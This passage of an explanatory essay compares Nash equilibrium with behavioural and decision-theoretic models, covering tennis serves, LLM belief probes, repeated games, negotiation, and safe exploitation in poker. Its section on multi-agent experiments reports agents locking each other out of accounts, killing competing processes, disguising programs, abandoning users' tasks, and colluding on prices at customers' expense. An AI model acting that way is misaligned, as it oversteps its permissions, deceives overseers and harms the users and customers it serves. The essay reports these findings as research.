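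Researchers also have no agreed way to turn several equilibria into one prediction. Averaging over them, as Wright and Leyton-Brown did, implies that people are equally likely to settle on any of them, which is implausible in the concert game. Choosing the equilibrium that best fits the observed choices isn't prediction. A game can also have several quantal response equilibria, and to choose among them researchers conventionally follow one path of solutions as λ increases from zero. A good selection rule might raise the score of Nash equilibrium, but it couldn't explain choices that have probability zero in every equilibrium.

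### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

Professional athletes play the same kind of game thousands of times for high stakes, so they should be a better test of equilibrium. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) treat a tennis serve as a version of matching pennies. The server aims left or right, the receiver guesses which side to prepare for, and the server does better when the guess is wrong.

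Suppose the server wins these percentages of points:

| | Receiver prepares left | Receiver prepares right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve left** | 50% | 80% |
| **Serve right** | 70% | 60% |

If the receiver prepares for each side half the time, the server wins 65% of points in either direction. If the receiver prepares for the left only 30% of the time, serving left wins 71% and serving right wins 63%, so the server should serve left more often. Observers can't see which side the receiver prepared for, but they can check whether both directions win equally often, as equilibrium requires. Each serve's direction should also be independent of the previous ones, since otherwise the receiver could predict it.

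Students in laboratory games depart from equilibrium because they choose actions in the wrong proportions and their choices depend on what they did before. But Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that win rates in ten major men's tennis matches, with about 3,000 serves, were consistent with equilibrium. Studies of football penalties found something similar. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined 1,417 kicks and found a significant difference between the scoring rates on the two sides for only two of 22 kickers, where chance alone would produce about one. The penalty results are weaker evidence than they seem, because most players take few penalties and a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time.

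Gauriot and colleagues repeated the tennis test with nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches, recorded by the ball-tracking system used at major tournaments. Even with so much data, they found no significant difference between the men's win rates in the two directions. The women's results fitted equal win rates less well, though much better than those of students in a classic laboratory experiment. Because the test has a random element, they ran it many times, and it rejected equal win rates in about 45% of runs for women's first serves and in every run for the students.

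The receiver's behaviour equalises the server's win rates, so Gauriot and colleagues divided the matches by the receiver's ranking. Women's matches fitted the theory when the receiver was higher-ranked, but clearly didn't when the receiver was lower-ranked. Men and women may differ because the serve matters more in men's tennis, where servers win 64% of points compared with 58% in women's, so a male receiver loses more by being predictable.

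Neither men nor women passed the second test, because the direction of a serve depended on earlier serves. This dependence was weaker for men than for women, and weaker for higher-ranked men than for lower-ranked men.

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024), Anderson, Rosen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about win rates. They added a third direction, serves aimed at the receiver's body, and let the chance of winning depend on the score and on where the server had aimed the previous two first serves. A player who has just served to one spot may find that spot easier to hit again, so some dependence on earlier serves could be compatible with equilibrium. But in equilibrium, every direction must give the server the same chance of winning the whole service game, at every score and after every sequence of serves. They rejected this prediction for most of the elite players they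 studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic.

A server's average win rates to the left and right can be equal even when he is choosing badly. Suppose that after half of his serves, going left wins 70% of points and going right wins 60%, while after the other half the figures are reversed. If he always chooses each side half the time, he wins 65% of points in both directions and passes the simpler test. But he could win 70% by choosing the better side each time.

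Anderson and colleagues estimated that the best serving strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. Some of this gain comes from tennis scoring, which magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of service games. The estimate also assumes that Djokovic wouldn't adapt, but he would eventually notice a fixed pattern. Anderson and colleagues advise players against using one, and they also calculated less predictable strategies, which still gave a significant gain.

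The tennis study attributes servers' missed opportunities mainly to wrong beliefs. Most servers behaved as if they were trying to win the current point and did nearly as well as possible given what they seemed to believe, but they misjudged their own and the receiver's strengths. In the laboratory, by contrast, errors in choosing explained most of the failure. Professionals may have learned to act well on their beliefs without getting enough clear feedback to correct them. Nash equilibrium can still predict a player's overall win rates in the two serve directions well, but it is less useful for predicting the next serve.

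Experience doesn't seem to transfer well between settings. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers followed equilibrium in abstract laboratory games, but a later study couldn't replicate the finding, and Wooders argued that the original data didn't support it. Gauriot and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert chess players, who might be expected to reason backwards well, played the centipede game much like students. Results also differ between sports. Anderson and colleagues describe strong support for equilibrium in football penalties but strong evidence against it in American football play-calling and baseball pitching.

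### Markets and repeated play

Laboratory markets provide some of the best evidence for equilibrium models. In experiments that Vernon Smith published in 1962, buyers and sellers called out offers for an imaginary good, each knowing only their own value or cost. Within a few rounds, prices usually settled near the level at which supply equals demand, even though no trader had enough information to calculate that level. This is a competitive equilibrium, which differs from a Nash equilibrium but is also a state that nobody has a reason to leave.

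An equilibrium model can predict the outcome of a market well even if its account of the traders' reasoning is wrong. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the traders with programs that made random offers and could not trade at a loss. The programs still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, so the model's success may have little to do with skilful reasoning.

Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that equilibrium theories may be more useful when people play repeatedly, but they also cite an experiment by Seth Frey and Robert Goldstone in which repeated play didn't converge to equilibrium. The learning theorems discussed earlier give reason to expect such results, since convergence depends on whether players can learn to predict one another.

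### Choosing a model

For people who meet once in an unfamiliar game, a model that allows for limited reasoning and errors is the better choice. It predicts how often a population will choose each action, which is enough to set a price or design an experiment. Identifying a particular person's level of reasoning requires observing more of their choices. Nash equilibrium becomes more useful when the same people face the same situation often, see the results clearly and lose something when others can predict them. It also works when everyone knows what to expect from an established convention.

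Quantal response equilibrium is often a reasonable compromise for cases in between. It represents players who have learned roughly how others behave but still make mistakes. It needs an estimate of λ, though, and an estimate from inexperienced players could be far too low for experts.

Once a model includes errors, changing its assumptions about beliefs often matters less than changing its assumptions about the errors. The evidence against Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't show that people are good expected-utility maximisers with unusual beliefs. A decision-theoretic player who predicts that her opponent will play his exact best response will be too confident, even if she knows precisely what he believes. This overconfidence matters in designing agents that work with people. Researchers have also begun fitting the same behavioural models to language models, as in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k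 Players in Behavioural Games* (2026).

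## Which approach better predicts what AI agents do?

Osborne's two components of Nash equilibrium, rational choice and correct beliefs, are easier to examine in language models than in people. Researchers can ask a model what it expects an opponent to do, compare the answer with the opponent's program, and check whether the model's action is a best response to that answer. If the model's weights are published, researchers can also search its internal *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for information about the opponent.

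The question divides into whether a model forms an accurate belief about the other player, whether it acts on that belief, and whether several models playing together end up near an equilibrium. If the model's belief is wrong, an equilibrium prediction will usually fail, but a decision-theoretic prediction can still be correct.

### Does a model know what its opponent will do?

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Most of the experiments used repeated games with two actions per player, random payoffs and an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. The model saw all past moves but not that probability. The study also used three-player Kuhn poker, a simple card game in which each player has one hidden card and the others must infer it from the betting, and the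 Chameleon game. In Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

Sobotka and colleagues asked the models directly about these hidden facts. They also trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a hidden fact from a model's activations without changing the model. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five facts. The exception was the secret word in the Chameleon game, for which they had to use a cruder kind of probe.

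One of the five facts was the mixed Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game that nobody had played yet. The probes recovered it fairly well, whereas the models' stated answers were worse than always guessing the average. To check that the probes weren't doing the calculation themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the raw payoffs and moves. For Llama, this formula did almost as well as the probes at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which takes only counting, but no better than chance at finding the equilibrium. The network must therefore have already done part of the calculation.

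The models' beliefs about their opponents were less accurate when they took more steps to form. In one set of games, the prompt described two types of opponent and the model had to work out which it was facing. When the types differed only in how often they chose each action, accuracy with the larger models was above 75%. When each type behaved differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to find each type's equilibrium strategy and compare it with the opponent's moves. Accuracy was then sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing. Game theorists make this same inference from payoffs to actions whenever they use an equilibrium to predict play.

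The models also updated their beliefs less well as a game went on. In one prompt, the first type of opponent chose action A 28% of the time and the second type 63%. Each time the opponent chose A, a model following Bayes' rule would multiply the odds that the opponent was the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, in any round. The probes showed that Llama's beliefs moved by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. Across the models, the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen below half its initial value by round 10.

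Kang's convergence theorem assumes Bayesian updating throughout the game, so it doesn't describe these models well. Slow updating does little harm against an opponent who never changes strategy, because the early rounds have already supplied most of the evidence. It could do much more harm against an opponent who does change. Sobotka and colleagues found a slower version of the same decline in the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered.

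Newer models also seem better at working out whom to trust. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a Claude model had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The model had no warning that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict an honest scout. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

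### Does it act on its belief?

An accurate belief didn't guarantee a good choice. On a scale where 0 is the average payoff from choosing at random and 100 is the best payoff possible against the actual opponent, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 34 in the repeated games. A best response to the belief that the probe found in its activations would have scored more than 97.

Across the three open-weight models, responding to these beliefs would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. This figure makes the failure look more uniform than it was, because it counts any improvement, and a model could improve its payoff if it gave even a small probability to the worse action. But Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they considered only the action each model thought it was most likely to choose, and when they used the models' stated beliefs instead of the probes.

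Some of the errors depended on how the actions were labeled. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B. Listing B first in the prompt did not remove the preference for A. Quantal response models assume that errors depend on payoffs, not on an action's name, so a researcher who fits one to a language model could mistake a preference for a letter for a strategic error.

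Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the beliefs they had found affected the models' choices. They altered the activations to resemble those of a model facing a different opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the model's strategy in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the beliefs influenced the choice only weakly. Stating the belief in the prompt had a much larger effect, but it didn't consistently raise the payoff.

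In all these games, the prompt told the model to reply with only its action. GPT-5.4 mini did much better under the same restriction. Best responding to its own stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, mostly lost the preference for particular letters.

In these results, the older open-weight models' main weakness was that they often failed to use information they had. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiments, GPT-5.4 mainly had trouble forming accurate beliefs. Expected utility may therefore describe newer models better than older ones, at least in small games, as long as the analyst uses the model's actual beliefs rather than the ones it ought to have.

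### Good play without good beliefs

A model can make good choices without understanding its opponent. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) provide a clear example in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed opponents. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and the cooperator 0. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance that the game would continue after each round.

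Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and measured the probabilities the model gave to the five possible opponents and to its own two actions. The table compares these probabilities before any reasoning and after all of it, over 50 games of 30 rounds with each opponent. The grim opponent cooperates until the model defects, then defects in every round after that.

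| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Probability of best action, before | Probability of best action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Against the random opponent, the model chose the best action with probability 0.87, though it identified the opponent with an accuracy of only 0.26, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Defecting is the best response to any opponent who ignores the model's moves, so a program that always defected would have scored 100% without any belief about its opponent. The model could likewise mistake a random opponent for one that always cooperates or always defects and still choose correctly. It could have a reason to cooperate only if it believed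 the opponent would react to its moves.

The high score against the grim opponent is misleading for a different reason. With a 70% chance that the game continues after each round, cooperating throughout is worth 3/0.3 = 10, while defecting at once is worth 5 + 0.7 × 1/0.3 ≈ 7.3. The model should therefore have kept cooperating, but it tended to defect early. After that, defecting was its best action in every round, so it scored well even though its own early defection had left it worse off. A player could do the same under the standard that Leike and colleagues used for Thompson sampling.

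Against tit-for-tat, reasoning made the model's choices worse. Once both players had been defecting for a while, the ten rounds in the prompt looked the same as play against someone who always defects. Mistaking tit-for-tat for such a player discouraged the model from cooperating, the only move that would have revealed the mistake. Its probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. Cooperating once after a mutual defection would have made tit-for-tat cooperate again, which was worth 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, compared with 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 for defecting forever.

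In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat where the model ultimately misidentified its opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning.

An experimenter who wants to infer beliefs from choices needs opponents that call for different responses. Tit-for-tat and an opponent that always defects meet this condition, but the same response is best against a random opponent and one that always defects. Sobotka and colleagues encountered a similar problem in their hardest identification task. Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, even though the opponent's type was especially difficult to recover from Llama's activations. It may have responded to the opponent's past moves without working out the type.

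Earlier research on repeated games mostly relied on outward behaviour. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cite *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Elif Akata and colleagues, among studies in which models struggled to restore cooperation after a betrayal. A player could behave this way because it is unforgiving or because it has mistaken a tit-for-tat opponent for one that always defects. A designer would need to know which explanation is correct to change the behaviour.

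The reasoning traces give some support to the decision-theoretic view that a player first predicts what its opponent will do and then chooses an action. Changes in the model's belief about its opponent predicted later changes in its intended action better than changes in intended action predicted later changes in belief. The model settled on its final belief between 29% and 88% of the way through its reasoning, depending on the opponent, but committed to an action only near the end. However, the prompt had told the model to think about what the opponent was likely to do and what action would serve it best, so the prompt may explain this order.

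### Programs that describe play

Researchers can also study a player's reasoning by searching for a program that predicts its moves. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, did this for repeated rock-paper-scissors. They used existing data from 411 people who had played 300-round games against 15 bots. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B against the same bots.

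A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In equilibrium, a player chooses each move a third of the time, which earns an average of 2/3 of a point per round against any opponent. But the bots were predictable. Some followed a simple pattern 90% of the time, so a player who knew the pattern could earn at least 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.6 points per round. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves and tried to exploit them.

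Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the bots with fixed patterns, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the games went on, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of a long history. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex fixed pattern.

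Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score well. Each program used the history of a game to give probabilities for the player's next move, and was scored on accuracy and simplicity. For people and for every model, the best programs predicted much better than Nash equilibrium and better than an established type of behavioural model. They did at least as well as a neural network, which is much harder to interpret.

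Wang and colleagues compared the simplest programs that predicted almost as well as the best one. All of them used past rewards to learn which moves worked well, and all recorded the opponent's behaviour. The program for people recorded only how often the opponent had chosen each move. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded, for each pair of moves, how often one followed the other, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept an even more detailed record.

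Suppose a bot repeats rock, paper, scissors forever. A record of which move follows which predicts it perfectly after a few rounds, but a record of overall frequencies doesn't help, because the bot plays each move a third of the time. The program that models people could still learn to beat this bot, because it also recorded which of its own moves had won after each combination of moves. But it would first have to try different moves after each combination, which may be why people took longer to do well.

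None of the programs represented the opponent as modelling the player, which puts all the players at level 1 in the cognitive hierarchy model. A level-1 player is poorly equipped to beat a bot that tries to predict it, and both people and models had limited success against such bots.

The programs are hypotheses about how the players decide, and other programs might predict equally well. Still, they are good evidence that models of human behaviour can't simply be reused for AI agents. The programs for GPT 5.1 and the two Gemini models predicted one another's play well but predicted people less well, and the program for people was also less accurate for the AI models.

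The bots were not in equilibrium, so a player maximising expected utility should have departed from it too. The poor score of Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't mean that the models played badly. The decision-theoretic approach predicts this departure, but it doesn't predict every feature of the programs. For example, the programs for people, the Gemini models and GPT OSS 120B also included a tendency to repeat the previous move.

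Findings about particular models become outdated quickly. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2024 study by Fan and others found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played rock-paper-scissors no better than chance and that GPT-4 was still worse than people. None of the experiments described here tested Google's Gemini 4, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, which have all been released since.

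### When models play one another

Tests against scripted opponents can't show whether models reach an equilibrium together. Anthropic studied groups of Claude agents that shared computers, code and tasks. Each group usually consisted of copies of one model. Between them, the experiments covered Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.6 and 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. All the games were bad, but the groups coordinated in different ways. Groups of 80 Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents proposed about 900 changes to the shared code, and most were never merged, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and got most of their changes merged.

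Agents that keep to separate files divide the work much as the two air-defence units divide the missiles. Once each agent has its own files, one that starts editing another's is likely to cause a conflict, so the arrangement can be stable. Working on shared files can also be stable if all the agents expect it and manage it well. Equilibrium analysis can explain both patterns, but it wouldn't have predicted which model would adopt which pattern.

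Sharing work did help in a search for security flaws. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents that could talk on a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the code assigned to the separate agents, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient. The group's main advantage was that its agents could choose where to look and specialise.

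The agents' similarity caused trouble when they needed to make different choices. In an early run of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. Each tried to get its own jobs through by sending requests more often, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players, since each agent gains by sending more requests, but all of them lose when they all do it.

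In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Mutual defection is the equilibrium of a single round, so the equilibrium prediction looks right. But an agent that reasons evidentially should cooperate with a copy, and these agents could also have agreed to cooperate for the sake of future rounds. Anthropic gives no figures for this experiment and doesn't establish why they defected. (In its pricing games, agents sustained cooperation with one another at their customers' expense.)

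Agents can also fail when their interests are identical. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, when combined with the others', pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

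Sharing every fact and voting for the better option would be an equilibrium of this game. But if no agent will change its vote in response to new information, no agent gains by sharing any, so a group that ignores its private information can also be in equilibrium. An analyst has to know how readily these agents share information and act on what others share to predict the result.

In one experiment, three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised their own programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

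The conflict began when agents mistook others that were following orders for hostile ones. The truces are harder to explain as expected-utility maximisation if an agent's payoff comes only from carrying out its instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned the task their users had given them. The losers may have had other aims, such as avoiding damage, but an analyst can explain almost any result by adding aims afterwards. Neither approach makes a firm prediction until someone specifies the agents' aims.

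### Negotiation between agents

Bargaining theory makes more definite predictions. Suppose a seller will accept $60 or more and a buyer will pay up to $100. If both name a price simultaneously and trade only when the prices match, every price from $60 to $100 is a Nash equilibrium. Nash's separate *bargaining solution* selects one of them. When both sides value money in the same way, it divides the gain from trade equally, which gives a price of $80. If the seller has another offer of $80, the range narrows to $80 to $100 and the solution rises to $90.

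Language models don't reliably respond to this kind of leverage. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models in bargaining scenarios, including six where one side had more power. People adjusted smoothly to the situation, while the models tended to fix on one end of the range of possible agreements, whatever their bargaining position.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people and several language models with Bayesian agents, programs designed for the task. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, but they still gained the most. Aggressive proposals can have a higher expected value even when they are rejected more often. For example, an offer worth 10 to the proposer with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected value of 4, while an offer worth 4 with a 90% chance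 has an expected value of 3.6. The language models gained about as much in total as people did, but made more conservative proposals. A program that maximises expected utility is therefore not yet a good stand-in for a language model in this type of bargaining.

Both what an agent offers and how it expresses itself can affect a negotiation. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of the value. In a bargaining model based only on payoffs, a friendly tone shouldn't affect the price, but a decision-theoretic agent can account for this effect by learning how tone changes the chance of acceptance. However, the competition doesn't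 show that warmth itself caused the better results, since people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects.

Differences in ability matter too. *PieArena* (2026) reports that the best language agents negotiate as well as business-school students. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's paid around 2% more than when the agents were equally capable. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a comparison of five leading models, but Yale's announcement didn't name the models or the winner.

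Some negotiating errors don't depend on beliefs. In one of Stanford's examples, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the agent agreed to pay $900. If $500 was a firm limit, walking away was better whatever the agent believed about the seller, so better predictions of the seller wouldn't fix the error.

An agent may also not know what its owner wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Claude agents then traded the books on their behalf. Each agent ranked ten books, and its ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Changing the model affected the negotiating results more than changing the agents' instructions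 did.

Both approaches take a player's payoffs as given. In Project Swap, an agent that predicted every other trader perfectly could still have ended up with a book its owner didn't want, if it had misjudged what its owner wanted.

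## When should a designed agent play an equilibrium strategy, and when should it respond to a model of the others?

Once a designer knows what an agent's owner wants, the agent can either play its part of an equilibrium, whoever the other agents are, or form a model of them and respond to that. The case for equilibrium is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against every opponent.

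### The guarantee in zero-sum games

Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives Ann the same expected payoff, called the *value* of the game. If she plays an equilibrium strategy, she gets at least this value on average, whatever Bob does. This is because Bob's equilibrium strategy is already his best response to hers, so any other strategy gives him the same or less, and whatever he loses, she gains. So she doesn't need to know anything about him or assume that he is rational.

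In matching pennies, Ann wins a dollar when her coin matches Bob's and loses a dollar when it doesn't. The value of the game is 0, and Ann can guarantee that average by randomly showing heads half the time. If Bob shows heads 60% of the time, this equilibrium strategy still earns her 0 on average, while always showing heads earns her 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 dollars a round. But if she is wrong about Bob and he always shows tails, always showing heads loses her a dollar a round.

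Ann could compromise by playing the best response with probability *w* and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. She would earn 0.2*w* if her model is right and lose at most *w* if it is wrong. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more an opponent who knows the strategy can gain against it than against an equilibrium strategy. It is 0 for Ann's equilibrium strategy, 1 for always showing heads and *w* for the compromise.

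The risk is large compared with the gain. If Ann thinks her model is right with probability *r*, and expects the worst if it is wrong, showing heads is worth 0.2*r* − (1 − *r*). This is positive only when *r* is above 5/6. She also needs time to become that confident. In 100 rounds, the number of heads from an unbiased opponent typically differs from 50 by about 5, so 60 heads is only weak evidence of a bias. She loses nothing by waiting, but if her opponent changes his habits every 100 rounds, her model will always be out of date by the time she trusts it.

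Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* that a cleverer rule wouldn't help. Suppose Ann wants to win at least *w* a round on average whenever her model correctly predicts that Bob always shows the same side. She must show heads with probability at least (1 + *w*)/2 when the model predicts heads, and at most (1 − *w*)/2 when it predicts tails. If it predicts tails but Bob always shows heads, she loses at least *w* a round on average, so the compromise is the best trade-off available in matching pennies.

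### Best responses in poker

More complicated games offer a better trade-off between exploiting a model of the others and limiting losses if the model is wrong. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) built approximate best responses to seven programs that play two-player Texas Hold'em, usually after observing 5 million hands from each. It then tested every response against all seven programs and an approximate equilibrium player.

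The best responses did extremely well against the programs they were designed to beat and badly against almost all others. A60, a weak program, lost 2,170 points a hand to the best response designed for it. A point is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 points a hand. The equilibrium player won only 93 points a hand from A60, but all six of the best responses designed for other programs lost to A60.

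Johanson and colleagues proposed the *restricted Nash response* as a compromise. Ann assumes that Bob follows her model with probability *p*, and otherwise plays as well as he can against her. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a larger game that begins with a random draw that only Bob sees. The draw determines whether he must follow the model or can choose freely. Ann plays an equilibrium strategy of this larger game. When *p* is 0, her strategy is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and when *p* is 1, it is a best response to the model.

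In matching pennies, this makes Ann's strategy switch suddenly at *p* = 5/6. Below that, when Bob is free he can show tails often enough to bring his overall frequency of heads down to one half, so Ann plays her usual equilibrium strategy. Above it, he can't, so she should always show heads. In poker, the change is more gradual because a strategy covers many separate decisions. Some changes to it win a lot from the modelled opponent but give a clever opponent little to exploit. Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response earns as much against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable.

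They chose *p* to keep each response's exploitability near 100 points. The table averages their results over the seven target programs.

| Strategy | Points per hand against its target | Points per hand against the others |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 563 | −152 |
| Restricted Nash response | 207 | 35 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 64 | 55 |

On these averages, the restricted response does better than equilibrium play when the chance of facing its target is above about 12%. But two very weak programs account for much of the best responses' 563 points, and none of the opponents was trying to exploit Ann's strategy.

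The value of *p* can differ from one decision to another, so an agent can trust its model more where it has seen more of the opponent's play. Johanson and Bowling introduced this approach, called *data biased responses*, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*. More data doesn't always produce an accurate model, though. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) shows that existing methods can fail to converge to an opponent's true strategy, and proposes one that does.

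### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini (2023) report in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved their conjecture in 2015. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method relies on *gifts*, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's payoff even against equilibrium play.

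Suppose Bob can also hide his coin in matching pennies, in which case he pays Ann 50 cents whatever she shows. If she plays her equilibrium strategy and he hides the coin twice, she is a dollar ahead. She can show heads for certain in the next round, which risks a dollar, and still expect at least the value of the game over the whole match. If Bob shows tails, she has used up his gifts and returns to equilibrium play. If he shows heads, she has two dollars to risk. The method counts what Ann's strategy earned in expectation, so winnings from luck don't increase the amount she can risk.

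Ordinary matching pennies has no gifts, because Ann's equilibrium strategy has an expected payoff of exactly 0 against everything Bob can do. If she insists on complete safety, she can't take advantage of him even if he shows heads a thousand times in a row. A designer who wants an agent to exploit opponents in such a game has to accept some risk.

The method also requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which isn't available in the largest games. Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so programs solve a simplified version, and the resulting strategy is somewhat exploitable in the full game. Jeary and Turrini therefore guarantee only that the agent does no worse than its starting strategy would in the worst case. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) relaxes the traditional standard for the same reason.

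### Checking a strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, check the exploitability of each strategy directly. Their program plays Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, and starts with an equilibrium strategy. It sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 types of situation and records how often the opponent takes each action. It puts a confidence interval around each frequency and treats a departure from equilibrium as real only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency. It then assumes the smallest departure that the interval allows.

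From this cautious model, the program computes restricted responses for several values of *p*. Before playing a response, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the response if that amount exceeds 0.15 chips a hand. A wrong model can therefore make the agent miss chances to exploit its opponent, but can't make it more exploitable than its designer allowed.

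Li and Huang tested several methods against 24 simulated opponents for 800 hands each. The table shows gains over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the hands.

| Method | Average gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
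| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The simple mixture was the best available compromise in matching pennies, but it is dangerous in Leduc. It earns slightly more than Li and Huang's method but is almost 14 times as exploitable, because half the time it plays a best response that a perfect opponent could punish severely. With the right value of *p*, a fixed restricted response performs nearly as well as Li and Huang's method. The main advantage of checking is that the designer doesn't have to find this value by luck.

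The budget matters most against an opponent who sets a trap. One test opponent played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. With the budget, the agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 without it.

Playing safely also limits the gains, and the method captured only about 18% of what a player with perfect knowledge would have gained. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about a thousand observations, and 800 hands provide only tens of them for each type of situation. Among 12 opponents whose play was slightly wrong everywhere, the program found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth about 1.3 chips a hand to a best response, but the situation in which they blundered came up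 so rarely that the program gained nothing.

### Three systems from 2026

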